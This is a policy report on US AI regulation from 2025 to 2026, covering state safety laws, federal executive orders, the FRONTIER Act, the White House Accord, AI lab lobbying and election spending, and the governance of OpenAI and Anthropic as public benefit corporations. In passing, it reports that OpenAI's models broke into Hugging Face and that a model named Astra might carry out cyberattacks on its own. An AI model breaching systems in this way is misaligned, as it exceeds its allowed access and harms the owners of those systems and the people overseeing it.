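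Congress considered a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. OpenAI then tried to limit the burden of state law in an August letter to Governor Newsom. It suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI also warned that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs. It lobbied against SB 53 that year, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), while Anthropic endorsed the bill.

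By 2026 OpenAI had a name for a different approach, reverse federalism. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, gives the fullest account of it. States would pass laws that mirror one another, the matching laws would amount to a national standard, and Congress would eventually adopt that standard. Lehane listed the elements he wanted states to copy:

- a documented safety framework, with published risk assessments
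- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

In the July article, Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and argued that federal experts should handle national security risks and highly technical reviews. Reverse federalism thus encourages other states to catch up with California, New York and Illinois but discourages any state from going much further. It gives OpenAI some of the uniformity that preemption would bring, although a state can ignore the advice.

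Five weeks later, in a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competitors and might also be necessary. OpenAI had already begun to adopt similar safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A rule requiring rivals to do the same would reduce OpenAI's disadvantage, whether or not it improved safety.

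In the 9 September article that called for mandatory national rules, Lehane also urged Congress to act before it adjourned and announced support for four California bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have most of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Set registration and independence rules for AI auditors | Auditors |
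| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Require screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it | DNA synthesis companies |

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement could affect only the governor's decision. Three of them put most of their duties on someone other than OpenAI. The endorsements are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to accept regulation than its August request, which concerned its own training runs. But Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. SB 813 also gives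 a state some responsibility for technical assessment, which in July he had wanted to leave to Washington. He still preferred federal standards for assessors, but accepted California's until Congress acted.

### What Washington has done

President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's Butler argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the order itself did not repeal any. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal law already overrides statutes like Colorado's AI Act, and EPIC disputed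 that theory too.

Federal pressure can affect state laws even when nobody has established a legal right to preempt them. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. xAI's lawsuit shows that a lab can try to overturn a state law in court without asking Congress for a new standard.

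Trump signed the order dealing with the models themselves on 2 June 2026, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. The order also directs security agencies to develop classified tests for identifying the models it should cover.

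Companies could formally refuse, but events in June 2026 gave them practical reasons to want clearer limits on federal power. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and asked OpenAI to restrict the release of another model to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

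The government then wrote its testing standards largely in private. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the government had shared a draft with the frontier labs and was collecting their comments, but had not published it. Outside experts couldn't read the draft while the labs were able to suggest changes. In September a coalition was still asking for the text, arguing that members of Congress needed it to write their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

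### The bill in Congress

The main federal bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI after release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains why the two are hard to separate. A rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a court might treat it as regulation of development if it effectively required the company to retrain the underlying model.

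The freeze drew opposition from both parties. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the freeze in court against other state laws, and Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee cleared the bills sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

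The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Its lightest duties would apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years. Those companies would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

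*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. This restriction would give developers some protection from sudden orders like those in June, although the administration could still act on other grounds.

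The July version of the bill narrowed preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but it dropped the three-year limit. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Despite the word "new", the sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover laws already on the books, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for companies that use AI.

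One way to judge this trade is to apply Anthropic's condition for preemption, which is that the federal regime be at least as strong as its own proposal and that the override be limited to specific functions. The FRONTIER Act's override is fairly specific, and the bill contains a real power to stop a model, which OpenAI's blueprint lacks. But the bill's coverage is narrower than that of Anthropic's plan. The hypothetical Company A, with a model trained on 3×10^25 FLOP and $600 million in AI revenue, would have every duty under Anthropic's plan and none under the bill. A strict reading of Anthropic's condition would therefore rule out the July version of the bill. OpenAI's conditions are easier to meet because it asks for a comprehensive federal framework without saying how strong it must be.

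The preemption clause changed again after the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary that made the bill's protections a minimum rather than a maximum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

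Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Senate was no closer to agreement. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the breakdown of the talks in late September, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican then blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. Democrats will control both chambers from January. They are more likely to want a floor, but Trump can veto whatever they pass.

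### Rules the industry writes for itself

Voluntary rules have often preceded legal ones in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks before any state required them, and SB 53 later made them compulsory for large developers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety practices. A company can adopt a voluntary practice within weeks and revise it as the technology changes, but it can drop it if it becomes expensive.

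The most prominent recent example came from the White House. In mid-September Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Trump dismissed the calls and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he joined six company leaders in signing the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

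1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
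4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The Accord contains no penalties and no duty to publish audits, so an auditor could report a serious fault to the board committee and the public might never learn of it. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and that the companies already did some of what it describes. Regulators can sue companies that deceive consumers about their practices, so a public promise can have some legal effect, but wording this general would be hard to enforce.

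The Accord has broad support. Meta joined, although it was not part of the government's May testing agreements and had refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Microsoft signed the EU Code but not the Accord. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The EU Code is voluntary too, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The main American labs apart from Meta signed all or part of it. Meta is still subject to the Act and has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The safety and security chapter is for models that pose systemic risk, which the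 Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, but companies helped to shape it. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts between November 2024 and July 2025. The experts held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest companies better access than everyone else. The labs had much of the technical knowledge that the experts needed, so some special access was hard to avoid. Outsiders could at least see what changed between the published drafts, which they couldn't do with the American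 testing standards in July 2026.

Lau and colleagues cite a July Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials were considering an independent AI regulator, somewhere between self-regulation and a government agency. Its model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency and can fine them or expel them from the business. A similar body for AI would draw on the industry's knowledge, as the Accord does, but would also penalise labs that broke the rules.

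### Why the labs' positions shifted

New evidence of danger explains some of the timing. On 15 July Lehane was warning states against adding too much to their laws. Six days later OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and by 21 August it wanted California to regulate the stage of development at which the break-in had happened. By then it had also concluded that its new model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. But OpenAI's reputation had suffered, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so its August post could reflect a changed view of the risks or mainly a wish to reassure regulators and investors. The break-in also can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had already asked Congress for audits and federal testing in early June.

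The wish for one predictable rule fits the longer record better. OpenAI wanted uniformity both in March 2025, when it asked for relief from state laws, and in July 2026, when it asked states to copy one another. It changed its method after the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously and states kept legislating. The sudden federal restrictions in June made predictability even more valuable. But this explanation does not easily account for the August request, because tougher requirements in California alone would have made the state's law less like New York's and Illinois's. Lehane later wrote that harmonisation didn't mean freezing the rules, which allows for such a step, but a company that cared only about uniformity would have had no reason to ask for it.

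It is harder to show that the labs favor whichever rulemaker they can influence most. Some evidence suggests they do. Lehane wanted technical reviews to go to federal experts with the capacity to "work closely with our teams", and the Accord lets the companies develop their own standards. Yet on 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding federal rules, though Congress wasn't about to pass any, and it endorsed California bills that it had earlier declined to support. If OpenAI had wanted only a friendly rulemaker, it could have accepted the self-policing that Trump preferred. Anthropic's condition on preemption is also evidence against this motive, because it would leave state legislatures in charge unless Congress passed a strong law.

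OpenAI's desire for a single standard therefore explains most of what stayed constant in its position, and the events of 2026 explain much of its willingness to accept a stricter one. Trahan's rewrite is a clearer test of the company's priorities than anything it has done so far, because the bill would create the mandatory national rules that Lehane requested but let California, New York and Illinois go further. OpenAI should be able to support the rewrite if it cares most about risk, but it has good reason to push for the ceiling on state rules to return if it cares most about uniformity.

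## What have lobbying and election spending changed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all set lobbying records since the start of 2025, and AI money has become a large force in American elections. The clearest case of a lab changing a bill came in August 2024, when California legislators rewrote parts of SB 1047 after Anthropic asked them to. Later changes to state bills also suited the industry, but it is harder to show that the labs caused them. In the 2026 elections, the main group favoring light regulation helped defeat one prominent opponent, but the new Congress is less likely to adopt the policies the group favors.

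### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised, but not which side they took.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | About $19 million, January to September |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $9.4 million, January to June |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million, April to June only |
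| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $5.6 million, January to September |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $3.8 million, January to September |

The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures combine totals from five 2026 sources: Fortune, PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*.

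Meta spent nearly nine times as much on lobbying as OpenAI in 2025, though Meta also lobbies on social media and child safety. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing faster. By September 2026, each had spent more that year than in all of 2025, and Anthropic had spent about 50% more than OpenAI.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae points out that the amounts the three companies declared add up to only $5.79 million, which is also a steep rise. It attributes the gap to different reporting methods, but those would make the companies hard to compare without changing the sum.

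The rise doesn't show that the companies were all pushing in the same direction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has proposed giving the federal government the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covered children's online safety, chip export controls and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's covered cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A lobbyist could argue for or against regulation on most of these subjects.

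The number of people lobbying on AI has grown too. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and counted each person once a year. About 90% of the lobbyists had filings that mentioned AI itself.

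The count includes anyone who raised AI even once, but misses lobbyists who described data centre work as "energy infrastructure". Most of these lobbyists don't work for frontier labs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and the tax software company Intuit with 51. Google had 45. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists, which include hospitals, drug companies and Walmart.

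Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but the Senate almost unanimously rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the year with the most AI lobbyists on record. Many lobbyists with different clients can make any major bill hard to pass, including one that the largest companies want.

### Who pays for the election groups

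A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It can't give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate its advertising with one, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits can buy political advertising without naming their donors, so a network that includes both may disclose only part of its funding.

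Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, launched in August 2025. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national framework in place of differing state laws. It has four parts: a main super PAC, an affiliate for Democratic candidates called Think Big, one for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

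Reports of the network's funding differ because they cover different dates and different parts of the network. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025, while the main super PAC's FEC filing showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. The difference could be pledges or money that went to other parts of the network.

By 31 March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC records. About 99% of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. Some accounts credit Andreessen and Horowitz with only $12.5 million each because they stop at the end of 2025. The pair's second gifts, totaling $25 million, would explain nearly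 all of the $25.2 million that Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving in the next quarter.

Larger totals for the same donors include money for other causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the Brockmans' political giving at $50 million. *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs and relatives of criminals* (Lubin, 2026) reports that they gave $25 million, equal to half that total, to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

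OpenAI is not one of Leading the Future's listed donors. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the company said in a blog post that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The group's positions are not OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since called for mandatory federal safety rules. But Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (2026) quotes an internal message in which Brockman wrote that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for staff. He and his wife had no plans to give more. They had earlier pledged a further $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Reuters cites. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI.

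Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Two former members of Congress founded the group as a counterweight to Leading the Future. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's $40 million is more than four times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The rules Anthropic wants would bind its competitors as well as itself, so its donations are not free of commercial interest either.

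Meta also used company money, but focused on state elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Meta launched two super PACs in 2025 to support AI-friendly candidates. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" for state races across the country. State legislators had written most of the AI laws that companies objected to, so those races could matter more to Meta than a few seats in Congress.

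Elon Musk's spending shows how little lobbying reports can reveal about a company's political influence. His social network, X, reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2025. Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), although he has many interests besides xAI.

### The Bores race and the November results

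Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was not close to being the front-runner at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign. Think Big later spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

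This was the industry group's best-known victory, but its money may not have decided the race. Bores started behind in a crowded field, and the pro-regulation side spent nearly twice as much. Attack advertising could still have been more effective per dollar or stopped a late rise. Polls from before and after the advertisements would be better evidence of their effect than the result alone.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where turnout is low and many candidates are little known. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win her Illinois primary and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a challenge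 from the left.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won (85%), as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59%), according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future had the higher success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who might have won without its support. An Intercept analysis that HR NEWS summarises found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

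The industry's side did badly in closer races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both won their primaries but lost the general election. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. But several Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The results therefore followed candidates' party more closely than their positions on AI policy, in a year when Democrats won both chambers.

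In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because someone can care a great deal about data centres and still vote for the party they always support. The article also concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature.

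The Leading the Future network has spent at least $54 million on campaigns but has so far failed to achieve its main goal, getting Congress to override state AI laws. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), that is far less likely after the election. The spending may still have bought goodwill. Think Big intervened in 15 Democratic primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Many of the candidates it supported will be in the majority from January, and their votes on the FRONTIER Act or its successor will be the first real test of whether the spending made any difference.

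The Bores race might also have frightened other legislators away from AI regulation. That effect would be easy to miss, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. But Illinois enacted compulsory audits in 2026, after Leading the Future had publicly targeted Bores as a warning to others, which is some evidence against such an effect.

### Four state bills

Companies report state lobbying separately, so the federal totals can't explain what happened to California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 3444. For these bills, the more useful evidence is what each company asked for and how the text changed.

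**SB 1047.** In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the California legislature offering to support Wiener's bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies for harm that had occurred instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August, an Assembly committee removed the division and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, but kept that power for imminent threats. The committee also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care", a standard more familiar to courts.

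Anthropic wanted the bill narrowed, and other companies, investors and researchers had also criticised it. But Wiener publicly said he had accepted some, though not all, of the amendments Anthropic proposed. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it.

OpenAI opposed the bill in an August letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Other opponents included Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, many start-up founders, some prominent AI researchers and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Musk supported the bill.

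Newsom vetoed the bill in September, as OpenAI wanted, but his stated reason differed from OpenAI's. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models, and he rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. His published reasons may not be his real ones, and the companies had lobbied him. But the bill had many other opponents, including senior figures in his own party, so we can't conclude that he would have signed it without OpenAI's letter.

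Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder from the start. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors. Before the final vote, legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September.

OpenAI's best-documented request was that European or federal commitments count as compliance, which it made in its August 2025 letter to Newsom. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which allows the state to let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. The letter also warned about costs for early-stage companies, and the higher revenue threshold is consistent with that warning. But a $500 million threshold gave OpenAI no relief, and investors and trade groups were making the same argument about start-ups.

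Removing the audits helped the largest developers more directly. The expert group that Newsom convened after the SB 1047 veto had written favorably about outside assessment, so its advice doesn't explain the change. Industry opposition might explain it, and so might Wiener's need for a bill that Newsom would sign. Neither OpenAI's letter nor Anthropic's later endorsement proves that a lab asked for the audits to be removed.

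In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than California's. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with language from California's law, SB 53, which Transformer described as gutting the bill. The final law doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the original bill. It is still stricter than California's law in some respects, such as its deadline for reporting incidents.

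Any of three pressures could have led Hochul to make the bill resemble California's law. Leading the Future had attacked the bill as part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress, and the rewrite followed within weeks. But the group opposed the bill altogether, and Hochul signed a version of it. Copying California also met a widespread demand for consistent rules, which OpenAI shared. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in the same week that Hochul's changes became public.

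OpenAI supported SB 3444, a February 2026 Illinois bill that would have given developers, including OpenAI, a safe harbour from liability for critical harms. OpenAI later withdrew its support, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to ask for this protection in early 2026 and that its backing was not enough to get it.

### When a change follows lobbying

A company may ask for a change that a legislator had already decided to make. Lobbyists also tend to work hardest on bills whose fate is uncertain, which are the bills most likely to change with or without lobbying. If ten groups request the same amendment, its adoption is weak evidence of any one group's influence. A company whose request fails may still have had influence, since the bill might have been stricter without its lobbying.

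More convincing evidence would be a specific written request that few others made, sent before the change and followed by matching text and an explanation from the person who changed it. The RAISE amendments fall well short of this, because the industry's attack was general and Hochul already had a model in California. The removal of audits from SB 53 is suspicious, but no request from a lab is documented. The SB 1047 veto did follow a written request, but many others also opposed the bill, and the official explanation contradicts OpenAI's argument.

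SB 1047 is the case that most directly connects a particular lab to particular changes in a bill. Anthropic requested amendments in a letter, legislators adopted several of them within weeks, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, credited the company. But Wiener had a reason to emphasise Anthropic's role, because approval from a safety-minded lab could help persuade Governor Newsom to sign. Anthropic was also not the only critic of the proposed regulator. The changes never took effect, because Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

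## Does a public benefit corporation answer to the public?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) promises to balance profit with a public purpose, but only its shareholders can sue it for breaking that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs with an added layer of oversight. A charity controls OpenAI's for-profit arm, and state attorneys general supervise the charity. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors. These additions matter more than PBC status, but neither lets members of the public enforce the company's purpose.

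### What Delaware law requires

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections, which work roughly as follows:

1. The company names at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Almost any positive effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, including artistic and religious ones.
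2. The directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.
3. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the report or hire anyone to check it unless its own certificate or bylaws require that.
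4. Shareholders can sue over the balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and it protects any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board could probably meet its duty either by giving up a large profit to reduce a modest risk or by accepting the risk to earn the profit.

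Under the statute, the public benefit provisions also create no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's purpose also refers to humanity's long-term benefit. A patient whose hospital lost its records to an AI-driven cyberattack is therefore among the intended beneficiaries of both companies. The patient might be able to sue either company for negligence, as with any company, but not for failing to balance profit against its mission.

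On one point PBC directors face fewer possible plaintiffs than other directors do. A casebook on the teaching platform H2O notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits in ordinary corporations. (In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its own directors.)

Listing on a stock exchange greatly lowers the minimum stake shareholders need to sue a PBC. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which made its outstanding shares worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that would be $22 billion, but because Anthropic is listed, shareholders would need only about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock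 at the $852 billion valuation that Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* gives for its latest funding round. Shareholders who meet the minimum don't have to take the public's side. They could argue that the board had neglected the mission or that it had sacrificed too much profit to it.

A Delaware company can also give up its public purpose more easily than it once could. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that the statute then had a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers. The current version has no such section, so the ordinary procedure applies, which normally requires approval by the board and a majority of the voting shares.

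xAI's exit attracted almost no attention. Elon Musk's company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, and had dropped the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change more than a year later, in August 2025.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics including a former OpenAI employee, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business,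 because they supervise charities and not PBCs.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists the main terms:

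- Only the foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that can vote on directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

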